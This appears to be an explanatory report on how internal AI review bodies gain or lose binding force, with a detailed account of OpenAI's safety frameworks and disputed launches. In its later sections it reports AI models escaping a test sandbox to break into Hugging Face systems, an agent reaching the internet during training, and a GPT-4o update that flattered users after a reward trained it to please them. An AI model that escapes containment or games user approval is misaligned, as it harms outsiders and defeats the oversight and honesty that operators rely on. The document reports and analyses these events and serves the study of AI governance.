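# Internal AI risk committees: how review bodies can be flexible and still bind the company

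## What is an internal AI review body, and how can it fail?

An internal AI review body is a committee, officer or board that an AI company sets up to examine a model or product before release. The reviewers read test results, ask what harm the system could do through misuse or accident, and judge whether the safeguards are good enough. They then approve the release, object to it or set conditions, such as more tests or a release to fewer users at first.

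Most leading developers have promised some form of internal review in a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which safeguards each level of model capability requires and who decides. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research nonprofit METR, compares twelve of these policies. All twelve developers say they intend to have some oversight of how they carry out the policy, but only nine name conditions for halting a deployment. The other three are Cohere, Magic and Nvidia, though Magic and Nvidia do name conditions for halting development.

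The two most important properties of such a body are its binding force and its review flexibility. Binding force is how far the company follows the body's decisions when it would rather not. Review flexibility is the body's freedom to vary the depth, speed and standard of review from case to case. The two are hard to combine, because a rule that allows quick reviews of harmless updates also allows them for dangerous ones.

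### Four forms

A management committee consists of senior employees, such as the heads of research, security, product and legal affairs. It can order more tests, delay a launch, or send the chief executive a recommendation, and it can act quickly because its members already know the product. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) identifies easier access to information as the key advantage of any internal board. The paper also lists drawbacks: senior management can disband an internal board at will, the board cannot enforce its decisions, and its members have less protection if they argue for unpopular measures.

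A risk officer is a single executive who heads the risk function, the staff who assess risk and do not report to the people who build or sell the product. The model comes from banking. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation across countries, describes a function that identifies, measures and monitors risks, recommends ways to control them, and reports on them. The function must also keep the firm's risk within the profile that the board of directors approved. This description does not include a veto, which is the power to stop or delay something without anyone else's agreement. A risk officer can veto a launch only if the company adds that power.

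A committee of the board of directors has a stronger formal position, since the board can replace the chief executive. According to the FSB, a risk committee advises the full board on how much risk the firm should take and oversees how senior management carries out that strategy. Its weakness is that many directors work part-time and, as Schuett and colleagues point out, depend on what management tells them.

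An advisory board of outsiders, such as academics and lawyers, can advise, publish its views and resign in protest, though a contract could in principle give it more power. Axon, which makes Tasers, had such a board, with two official meetings a year. In 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting the board, and nine of its eleven members resigned. A board that meets twice a year can comment on a company's direction but can hardly examine each release.

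### Who builds, who checks and who audits the checking

Auditors have a standard way to classify these bodies, the three lines model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). People with first-line roles build and sell the product and are responsible for its risks. People with second-line roles provide expertise, and they monitor and challenge the first line. The third line, internal audit, examines whether the other two do their work properly and answers to the board of directors. In July 2026, the IIA replaced its older position paper with a new text. The new text is mainly for the board, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position*, and Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, reports that the core structure is the same.

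In this model, a risk officer belongs to the second line, a board committee sits above all three lines, and outside advisers have no fixed place. A management committee is harder to place. If the head of product sits on it, a first-line manager is checking first-line work. The IIA permits such blending, so an organisation chart with three separate lines does not show who actually checks whom.

Internal audit would lose the independence that makes it useful if it held a veto, even though being the most independent of the lines makes it seem the natural choice. The IIA protects auditors' independence by keeping them out of management decisions and having them decline to give assurance on anything they were recently responsible for, so an auditor who approves releases can no longer audit those approvals.

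Authorities differ on how independent the second line can be. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) publishes a definition for banks under which the risk management function has "a responsibility independent from management". In the IIA's older paper, second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever the reporting lines. The IIA reasons that support and challenge are part of how managers reach decisions, so whoever supplies them takes part in managing. Both positions can hold at once, because a risk officer can assess a model independently and still be one executive among several when the launch decision is made. A direct line to the board, which the IIA regards as fully consistent with its model, helps with the problem of being one executive among several but does not remove it.

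European regulators have applied the scheme to AI. Developers who sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), agree to assign four responsibilities. Under the recommended arrangement, a board committee or another suitable independent body oversees risk, and executives such as the head of research or of product own it. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, handles support and monitoring and must not also run research or product development. Someone like the head of internal audit provides assurance. Smaller companies may use simpler versions. The firmest part of the measure is the separation of the monitor from the builders, but it gives none of the four roles the power to stop a release.

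### Too much resistance, or none

A review body can fail by holding up too many releases. If every release, from a flagship model to a small fix, must go through the same meeting and supply the same evidence, product teams have good reason to go around the body. They can call a launch an experiment, split it into updates too small to need review, or ask the chief executive for an override, a decision to go ahead despite the body's objection. If this happens often enough, the body will still meet but will no longer determine whether important launches go ahead.

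The opposite failure is the rubber stamp, a body whose approval changes neither the decision nor the product. It is hard to recognise from outside because a low refusal rate is weak evidence either way. A committee that approved its last fifty launches may not be examining proposals properly, or product teams may have fixed or dropped the weak ones because they knew what it would refuse. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, warn that anyone who measures control by counting how often superiors overrule subordinates must correct for this self-censorship.

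Voting rules can push a body toward one failure or the other. Schuett and colleagues observe that requiring a high quorum or a high majority may bias a board towards inaction. Inaction delays a launch if the committee must approve it, but lets the launch proceed if the committee must vote to block it.

### Formal and real authority

Laziness or commercial pressure can turn a review body into a rubber stamp, but the economists Aghion and Tirole showed that this can happen without either. They distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over decisions), and argue that information explains the gap between them.

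In their model a superior and a subordinate must choose one project, or none, from several that look identical at first. For each of them at least one project is bad enough that nobody wants to choose blindly. Both spend effort on finding out what the projects are worth. The superior succeeds with probability E, the subordinate with probability e. An informed superior picks her own favourite, worth B to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his favourite, which is worth αB to her on average. The number α, above 0 and at most 1, measures how well his preferred project serves her. She could refuse, but refusing brings her nothing and picking a project herself might bring a disaster, so she approves. Before the cost of her own effort, her expected payoff is

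EB + (1 − E)eαB

The superior always has the right to decide, but she controls the choice only with probability E, and the subordinate controls it with probability (1 − E)e.

If a release committee is the superior and a product team is the subordinate, each of the committee's approvals looks reasonable, and so does the effort it puts into checking. The superior does best to investigate until the marginal cost of further effort equals (1 − αe)B, so she looks harder when the stake B is large and less hard when she trusts the subordinate or knows that he is well prepared. A committee that has worked for years with a competent team will tend to check less, for sound reasons, but it is then more likely to miss a case in which the team is wrong.

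Overload and urgency widen the gap. A superior with many subordinates can give each less attention, so she endorses projects she would otherwise have rejected. When a product will soon be obsolete, a proper investigation uses up much of the time in which it could earn money, so she investigates only briefly, or not at all if she trusts the subordinate enough. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once it is finished. They also suggest that a subordinate with a doubtful project might submit it late to escape scrutiny, though the lateness could make the superior suspicious. Frontier AI, with its short product cycles and crowded launch calendars, fits these conditions fairly well.

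Control also reduces the subordinate's effort, because he gains less from finding good projects when the superior steps in more often. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm does best to leave its superiors somewhat overloaded, which makes a promise not to interfere believable. This advice may not suit a safety committee, because "best" in the model means best for the superior's own payoff, and the model contains no third party whom a bad project could hurt.

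The result also assumes that the subordinate's preferred project never leaves the superior worse off than doing nothing, which is often untrue in safety review. Aghion and Tirole drop this assumption in a footnote. If one of the plausible projects would do the superior real harm, and she can verify what the subordinate shows her, then her formal authority is useful even if she is uninformed. She can withhold approval until he produces evidence that rules out the harmful project. This is the best theoretical case for giving a review body a veto. The reviewers can know less than the builders, as long as they can refuse approval and check the evidence they receive.

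The second condition is the hard one to meet. In the theoretical model, verification is instant and free, but repeating a test of an AI model takes staff, access and computing power. Without these, a committee has to rely on what the product team tells it. Signatories of the European code commit to having their management bodies oversee the provision of such resources, including information and computing power.

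The company may also tell the committee less once the committee has a veto. In an extension of the model, the subordinate decides whether to share what he already knows, which would make the superior's own investigation easier. He shares it only if he expects to gain more from an informed superior than from getting his own way. If their aims differ too much, he keeps quiet, though he would have said more had the decision been his. Schuett and colleagues describe how a company may withhold facts from its ethics board, deliver them late or bury them in long documents. They advise boards to combine several sources of information, including internal audit and a few trusted employees.

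A risk officer with no formal power beyond giving advice can also have real authority over the launch if they ran the tests and understand them better than the chief executive does. Aghion and Tirole's argument is theoretical and includes no measurements, and they concede that systematic evidence on real authority is hard to collect.

### What the two failures cost

In this example, which uses invented figures, a launch has a 5% chance of containing a defect that would cost the company $200m. Reviewers catch 60% of defects and wrongly flag 10% of sound launches. Each flag delays the launch by one month, which costs $4m, and engineers fix any real defect during the delay.

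With no review, the expected loss per launch is 5% of $200m, or $10m. If flags bind, reviewers still miss two defects in every hundred launches, which costs an average of $4m per launch. They also flag 12.5% of launches, which adds $0.5m in delay, for a total of $4.5m. If managers override three flags in four, most of the defects that reviewers caught go out anyway, and the total rises to about $8.6m. If every launch has to wait a month, flagged or not, and reviewers find the same 60% of defects, the total is $8m, half from delay and half from missed defects.

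| Policy | Expected loss, 5% chance of a defect | Expected loss, 1% chance of a defect |
|---|---|---|
| No review | $10m | $2m |
| Flags bind | $4.5m | about $1.2m |
| Managers override three flags in four | about $8.6m | about $1.8m |
| Every launch waits a month | $8m | $4.8m |

For the safer product in the right-hand column, uniform slow review is financially worse than no review. The compulsory month saves the company money only when the defect rate is above about 3.3%. Below that rate, product teams are right to complain that the month loses money, and applying it to everything gives them a reason to evade review. Binding flags save more than they cost at any defect rate above roughly 0.33%.

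Out of 1,000 launches at the 5% rate, reviewers flag 30 defective ones and 95 sound ones. A manager who overrides a flag will see nothing go wrong about three times in four, and may conclude that the reviewers are timid. But overriding is a bad policy, because each flag carries a 24% chance of a $200m loss, which is $48m on average, against $4m for the delay. The $8.6m figure assumes that managers override real and false alarms at the same rate. If managers could pick out the 95 false alarms, the loss would fall to about $4.1m, slightly better than with binding flags, so the argument for letting them override depends on whether they know something the reviewers do not.

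The example leaves out a good deal. It assumes that the catch rate stays at 60% however the product team behaves, although teams may hide problems from strict reviewers or take more care because of them. It also assumes that every defect can be fixed within a month and that users lose nothing when a sound product is delayed.

The largest omission is harm to outsiders that the company does not pay for. Suppose a defect costs other people a further $800m, which is also an invented figure. At the 1% defect rate, the total expected loss is then $10m with no review, $8m if every launch waits a month and about $4.4m if flags bind. The compulsory month is now better than no review, although it was worse when only the company's losses counted. The company itself still expects to lose $4.8m with the compulsory month and $2m with no review, so a manager responsible only for the company's losses would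 still abolish it.

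## Who can stop a release, according to the developers' own documents?

Nine of the twelve safety policies that METR compared list conditions for halting a deployment, but a policy can do this without specifying who makes the decision. At OpenAI, the chief executive decides on a release, a committee of directors can stop it, and the group that examines the evidence can only recommend. Readers have to piece this together from several documents that the company wrote for different purposes between 2023 and 2026.

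### How a model reaches the reviewers at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the company's safety framework, gives the most detailed account. It applies only when a new or updated deployment has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold and no existing report on safeguards addresses the risk. OpenAI's examples include every frontier model meant for outside users and any agent that substantially extends the frontier of capability, even if only employees will use it. A change in how people can use an existing model also counts if it makes the earlier reports out of date. Letting customers fine-tune the model or releasing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) could do that.

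If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders from across the company, decides. This is one of the few questions on which the SAG makes the final decision. A product team therefore cannot exempt a launch simply by calling it a minor update, but someone still has to bring the doubtful case to the group. A model that OpenAI fine-tunes or distils from one below the first threshold ordinarily needs no further safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that its capabilities have risen significantly. The team that made the update is likely to notice such a rise first.

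The process also covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI removed persuasion from the process in the 2025 version because it did not fit the criteria. It now handles persuasion through rules for model behaviour, bans on using its tools for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. A model would not come before the SAG just for being unusually good at manipulating people.

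Three capabilities remain: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk, for example by automating whole cyberattacks against reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. High models need sufficient safeguards before deployment, and Critical models also need them during development.

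Before a deployment, staff run automated tests. Each test has a score, set in advance, which indicates that the model may have reached a threshold. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the SAG, which then determines whether the model has crossed the threshold or recommends closer study, such as laboratory experiments or testing by human experts. The scores alone do not decide the matter. The SAG also considers how reliable the tests were and may ask independent experts for an opinion.

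A second document, the Safeguards Report, covers the ways severe harm could occur in this deployment, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the remaining risk. OpenAI acknowledges that both reports parallel ones in the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, a rival developer. The SAG weighs the evidence and also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds.

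The SAG can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and recommend stronger ones or a different kind of release. The options don't include a plain refusal. The SAG is supposed to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks. This is sensible for most models, because a release to fewer users may remove the danger with little disruption. If no known safeguard would be enough, the group can advise against the launch only by recommending safeguards that nobody has built yet.

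OpenAI has become less specific about who prepares the evidence. The first version of the framework (OpenAI, 2023) assigned the tests, the forecasts and a monthly report to a dedicated Preparedness team, which could also ask the SAG to handle an urgent risk quickly. Appendix B of the 2025 version, which sets out who decides what, gives the team no role of its own. In August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) described a dispute about whether the team still existed. The *Financial Times* had reported that OpenAI disbanded it in July, and OpenAI replied that it remained. The dispute matters because the SAG judges reports that other people write.

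OpenAI also has more discretion over outside checks than it did before. In 2023, it promised that qualified third parties would audit its evaluations, at intervals the SAG specified or when the leadership or the board asked. Under the 2025 version, it brings in outside testers for a deployment if it considers this warranted and suitable testers are available.

### The chief executive decides

The SAG sends all its recommendations to "OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. The leadership makes every final decision, including whether to launch and whether to accept the remaining risk. It can also decide without the SAG, which OpenAI says, "for the avoidance of doubt", has no ability to "filibuster". If the SAG asks for another month of tests, the leadership can launch without waiting for them.

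The SAG can request evidence, but a launch does not require its approval. It therefore lacks the protection that a veto gives an uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model. Its influence depends on whether the chief executive finds its analysis convincing or would find it awkward to launch against its advice.

The leadership also appoints the SAG's chair and members. Members serve one-year terms, which the leadership may renew. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, and OpenAI expects this role to rotate. OpenAI uses annual terms to combine continuity with fresh perspectives, which is a reasonable aim in a fast-moving field. But a member who opposes an important launch may need the same executive's support to be reappointed. The 2023 version said the leadership would consult the board on these appointments. The 2025 version omits the consultation. It also sets no minimum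 size for the group, no limit on how many members may come from the teams that build the models, and no protection against removal before a term ends.

The framework requires models at the High threshold to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk before deployment. Read alone, this rule binds the chief executive, but "sufficiently" is not defined by a number, and the chief executive has the final say on whether the safeguards meet the standard. A chief executive can therefore reject the SAG's finding without breaking the rule, simply by disagreeing about whether the model satisfies it.

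The 2023 version set a firmer limit on releases. OpenAI scored each risk as low, medium, high or critical. It could release only models that scored medium or below after safeguards, and continue developing only those that scored high or below. Leadership also made the final decision on changes to the scores, so reviewers could not veto a release under this version either. Still, if OpenAI had released a model with a score of high, anyone in the company who could see the scorecard would have recognised the breach. Under the current wording, the same person would see a disagreement between experts and management about what is sufficient.

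The SAG approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm and form the basis for the thresholds. This gives the group some influence over which launches later receive close attention, but not the power to stop any of them.

### What OpenAI must write down

A company that can overrule its reviewers may still hesitate if it has to record doing so. OpenAI promises to document the relevant reports that the SAG receives, along with the group's decision and reasoning. Employees may request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, subject to limits on highly sensitive information. For major deployments, OpenAI also publishes the scope of its tests, the results for each tracked capability and its reasons for deploying the model. It may shorten or redact this material, for example to protect intellectual property.

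These duties fall short of a documented override, in which the company records why it went ahead against advice and names the person responsible. If the chief executive rejected a recommendation, OpenAI's files would contain the SAG's reasoning, and the company would publish its reasons for the launch. The framework does not require those published reasons to mention the SAG's objection. The right to request the summary is useful because an employee could compare it with what the company released and notice any difference.

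OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, also commits the company to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under which foreseeable conditions that justification might no longer hold. The conditions are the more valuable part. Suppose OpenAI accepts a cyber risk because its filters block nearly all requests for help with attacks, and lists a reliable way around the filters as a condition that would undermine this justification. If a user then finds one, reviewers can point to the written condition without reopening the whole argument about the launch.

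OpenAI must document its justification for deploying any covered model, so the requirement would also apply to a launch against the SAG's advice. Recommendations from the SAG and outside experts inform the document, but OpenAI does not commit to recording their disagreement with the outcome or naming the person who accepted the risk. Appendix B makes the chief executive responsible by default. The role can be delegated, so an outsider cannot be sure who made a particular decision.

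### From reversing a decision to halting a release

The directors are above the chief executive, and their written powers have changed three times since 2023. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) made the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) an independent board committee. Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired it. The other members were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone, and former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman. A year later, OpenAI converted its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission) controlled by its nonprofit. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records what OpenAI promised in return for the state's agreement not to object to the conversion.

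| Document | Power over a release | Information that reaches the directors |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework, December 2023 | The board may reverse a decision or order a different course | Each case that the SAG sends to the leadership, and a monthly report |
| Safety update, September 2024 | The SSC, "along with the full board", may delay a release | Briefings before major releases, and regular technical reports |
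| Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | The SSC may review a decision, and the board may reverse it or order a different course | Reports that the SSC requires from the leadership |
| Memorandum, October 2025 | The SSC may require safeguards or halt a release, and is to receive an "effective approval right" | The SSC's chair receives the information that the company's board regularly receives |

Under the 2023 framework, the board could reverse a decision only after the leadership had made it, and a launch did not have to wait for the board. If the directors learned of a problem a week after the release, they could order the company to withdraw the model, but they could not undo what users had already done with it. If OpenAI had released the weights, withdrawal would achieve little because other people would have copies.

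The 2024 power to delay a release is better suited to the purpose, because the SSC can use it before anyone outside the company has access. But its wording is ambiguous. "Along with the full board" could mean that the SSC and the board each have the power, or that the committee needs the other directors' support. The delay lasts "until safety concerns are addressed", and OpenAI did not specify who decides when they have been. If the leadership could decide this, it could end a delay the committee had ordered.

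OpenAI's 2025 framework omits the power to delay a release. It lets the board reverse a decision, as the 2023 version did, and gives the SSC the right to review decisions and demand information. It also drops the monthly report and the promise to send the board documents without a request. OpenAI's list of changes describes the governance edits as a clarification. The directors may not have lost much in practice, because the 2024 arrangement had already promised the SSC briefings and regular reports. But someone who read only the framework would conclude that the committee could ask questions and the full board could intervene afterwards.

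Under OpenAI's October 2025 memorandum with the California Attorney General, the Safety and Security Committee "has and will continue to have" the authority to require protective measures, up to halting a release, even if the risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee therefore does not have to show that the company broke its own framework, and it can stop a model that the Safety Advisory Group recommended and the chief executive approved. None of OpenAI's other documents gives anyone a clearer veto.

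OpenAI also agreed that a contract between the nonprofit and the company would give the SSC an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. If the committee does nothing, a launch that needs its approval is delayed, whereas a launch that it only has the power to halt goes ahead. The memorandum contains both provisions. It describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, but outsiders cannot observe that practice.

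The contract and the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority could resolve the question. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that follows OpenAI's compliance with the restructuring agreements, has called for the release of both. It also points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a "safety and security" decision. A narrow reading might cover the launch of a new flagship model but exclude a contract with a government or a change in how the company monitors its own systems.

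The committee has used its authority at least twice, according to testimony by Kolter that Not For Private Gain quotes.

### The directors who hold the veto

Under the memorandum, Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. He may attend the company's board and committee meetings as an observer, and he receives the information its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are told about safety. This keeps him as well informed as they are, but if management has told neither board about a problem, the SSC has to know enough to ask about it.

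Most of the other directors hold both positions. Under the terms in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two members of the nonprofit's board, including the SSC's chair, must be off the company's board within a year. In September 2026, with about a month left, Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not named the second of these members. OpenAI had appointed two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Both run companies that are OpenAI customers.

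A director who sits on both boards has to oversee a business in one role and may have to halt its most valuable product in the other. To address this conflict, OpenAI requires the company's directors and members of the SSC to consider only the company's mission on safety and security issues, and not the financial interests of stockholders. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A director who wants to delay a launch can cite the rule when colleagues object to the lost revenue. The rule does less to restrain a director who sincerely believes that the company needs the revenue to fulfil the mission, since that argument is also about the mission.

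The SSC's other limitation is staff. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The memorandum entitles the nonprofit to services and resources that it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the nonprofit and the company disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The directors may not have used this right to get help with oversight, although the company could have provided help without announcing it.

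### The version for regulators

The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a much lower bar for harm than the Preparedness Framework. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation, which is not one of the Preparedness Framework's three tracked capabilities. It says little about who decides on a release. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved", and OpenAI refers readers to Appendix B of the older Preparedness Framework for detail about who approves it.

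OpenAI's published document assigns oversight of systemic risk for the European Union to the directors of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited. OpenAI does not state whether they could keep a model off the European market if the chief executive in San Francisco wanted to launch it there. Oversight is one of four responsibilities in the EU's code, and the document does not identify an internal auditor or an executive who monitors risk independently of the people building the models. The document is only a public summary for European purposes, so the fuller version that the code requires may name both.

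Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a watered-down version of the old one. It notes, among other omissions, that the new text does not make the SAG responsible for determining whether a model has crossed a threshold or whether its safeguards are sufficient. It adds that California can penalise OpenAI for failing to follow the new framework, which makes the omissions more important. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for how it manages the most serious risks. Both descriptions are accurate. The SAG's duties are still in force as company policy, but only the Preparedness Framework sets them out in detail, and OpenAI did not designate that document as its framework under Californian law. A reference to Appendix B for "additional detail" is a weak way to incorporate those duties.

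Directors also have a modest role in changing the rules. The SAG reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework, and the leadership decides on them. For the newer framework, OpenAI's legal department runs the process and presents material changes to the SSC and the Irish board "for oversight", which does not clearly require their consent.

### Rules that a new model overtook

One passage in the 2025 framework resembles an automatic stop, since nobody has to recommend it. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. At the time, OpenAI had no such model and expected to update the framework before it had one.

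In August 2026, OpenAI found that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had announced it would rewrite its safety framework. OpenAI had also paused training for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold. By then, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had restarted the large run, although the framework still contained no standard for Critical models.

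Not For Private Gain describes the safeguards for Astra as improvised. OpenAI could reply that the rule requires it to specify safeguards, not to put them in the framework first, and that it did specify isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger protection of the weights, and more monitoring. The text allows this reading. It does not name anyone who must certify that the new safeguards meet a Critical standard, so the leadership decides this as it does other questions, even though the rule looked automatic and was meant to interrupt the leadership's own work.

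OpenAI has since begun to move the decision earlier, into training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of 28 September 2026, argued that structured safety documentation should be required to continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and feedback. The company was still working on a framework for this.

In November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to the public. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), both the model and its safeguards undergo a safety review before each move to the next stage. The SAG may examine the decisions at each stage, and the SSC oversees them. That "may" makes the SAG's role weaker than under the 2025 framework, which has it review every deployment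 in scope, and it is not clear which decisions can now go ahead without its review. Any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose a safety incident, and the SAG now has the final say if people disagree about publishing it.

The middle stage deserves as much attention as the public launch. Once employees use a model outside the research environment, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, and OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk. The memorandum with California gives the SSC oversight of both development and deployment, but the strongest measure it mentions is halting a "release", which it does not define. If the SSC wanted to stop OpenAI's staff from using a model, it could argue that internal use is a release, or that a ban on internal use is one of the lesser measures it may require. The leadership could dispute the first argument more easily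 than the second.

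## What happened when a launch was in dispute?

Formally, OpenAI's chief executive decides on releases and a committee of directors can halt them. Such powers are tested only when one person wants to launch and another objects. Outsiders know of few such disputes, mostly from journalists or the company's own later accounts.

### A test that went around the board

In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI set up procedures for a joint Deployment Safety Board. They agreed on capability thresholds that trigger a review before a model's first release or its later use in another product. Microsoft describes this arrangement in a statement of its safety policies and lists GPT-4 among the models reviewed under it.

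In late 2022, before GPT-4 was public, Microsoft tested a GPT-4 version of Bing on people in India. The Indian newspaper Madhyamam, summarising a *New Yorker* investigation, reports that the test bypassed the board and that OpenAI had advised against it. OpenAI's leadership reportedly did not know at the time. Tasha McCauley, then a director, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which chief executive Sam Altman had not mentioned it. The researcher Jacob Hilton said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

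It is odd that OpenAI advised against a test its leaders did not know about. Perhaps the advice came from more junior staff, or the leaders knew of the plan but not that Microsoft had gone ahead. Either way, the objection did not stop the test. Microsoft had the model and ran the search engine, so it could start without the board's consent. OpenAI could have made the board's approval binding by withholding the model until the board approved the test.

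The test seems to have done Microsoft no harm until February 2023, when the *New York Times* put a disturbing conversation between the new Bing chatbot and *Times* columnist Kevin Roose on the front page, and both companies hurried to reassure the public. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India had apparently met the same kind of behaviour months earlier. A review of the Indian test might have caught the problem while few people were using the product.

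Microsoft's account has changed. In 2023 it told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. Its spokesperson Frank Shaw later told the *New York Times* that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4. The company did not confirm that they had involved GPT-4 until after the *New Yorker* published its investigation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told the *New York Times* in 2024 that the safety board did nothing to stop a wider rollout once it learned of the tests. It is still not public whether the board discussed the bypass, or whether Microsoft had decided that a limited trial did not count as a first release.

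### The testers who thought something was off

In April 2025, OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, even though the people making the decision knew of an objection. Some of the company's expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The update had done well on automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it had liked it. OpenAI described what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May.

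OpenAI's launch tests did not measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The testers worried mostly about tone and style, and none of the testers named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI therefore had to choose between good scores and a vague complaint from experienced people, and it chose the scores, releasing the update on 25 April. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and called the launch "the wrong call".

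The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked because OpenAI had partly trained the model to please users. During training, it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It then counted users' approval in the trial as a reason to launch. The testers' impression was the only evidence without this bias.

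In its account, OpenAI writes that "we" made the decision and names no person or committee. The SAG had no clear role, because a model's personality is not one of the capabilities that OpenAI tracks under its Preparedness Framework. The testers could report a concern, but nothing in the account suggests that they could stop the launch or that anyone had to answer them in writing. OpenAI has not said how much a delay would have cost, but it would probably have been little, since this was one of several updates to a model already on sale.

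The company then promised to approve model behaviour explicitly before each launch. It would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release in its safety review, even when the evidence was qualitative and user trials looked good. This addresses the right failure, but it leaves open how many uneasy testers are enough to block a launch and who decides. A manager who wants to launch can therefore still conclude that the concern is too slight.

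### A rule that several departments approved

Meta's known failure was approving rules that let its chatbots have romantic or sensual conversations with children. The Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz described the rules in August 2025. They appeared in an internal document of more than 200 pages, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, which set out for staff and contractors what the chatbots were allowed to say. According to Reuters, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards, and so had its chief ethicist.

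Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them, and its spokesperson Andy Stone called them erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies. If Stone was right, several departments had approved a text that broke the rules they were supposed to apply. This is stronger evidence that the review was a formality than a low refusal rate would be, because outsiders could read what the reviewers had approved.

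Any of these departments could presumably have objected, though Reuters did not report whether one did. It is also unknown who wrote the passage, or whether each department read the whole document or only the part that concerned it. When several groups sign the same long text, each may assume another has checked the difficult pages. Adding a signatory can then weaken the review, unless someone is responsible for the whole document.

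Meta came under public scrutiny for approving the passage. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry within days, and 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about child safety. Meta could have removed the passage during the review with almost no effort.

### Astra: a release with conditions

OpenAI's disputes of 2026 are better documented. They followed a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Within three months, OpenAI had paused training twice, released one model with restrictions and cancelled another.

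| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 5 July | Began treating the Hugging Face intrusion as a security incident |
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that its coming model, Astra, was Critical for cybersecurity |
| 18 August | Described a two-week training pause and kept its largest run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and set out the terms of its release |
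| 20 September | Stopped a training run after an agent reached the internet |
| 25–26 September | Announced a wider pause in training |
| 28 September | Cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 2 October | Announced that training had resumed |

The case against releasing Astra came from OpenAI's own tests. In expert-led assessments, the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also found two unknown vulnerabilities during a test meant to measure something else. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had reached its conclusion the night before and was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements.

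About three and a half weeks later, OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient for release. It planned to offer Astra widely but limit the model's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers at first and a larger group of defenders later. Monitoring software would read the model's reasoning, check its actions and stop any that looked unauthorised.

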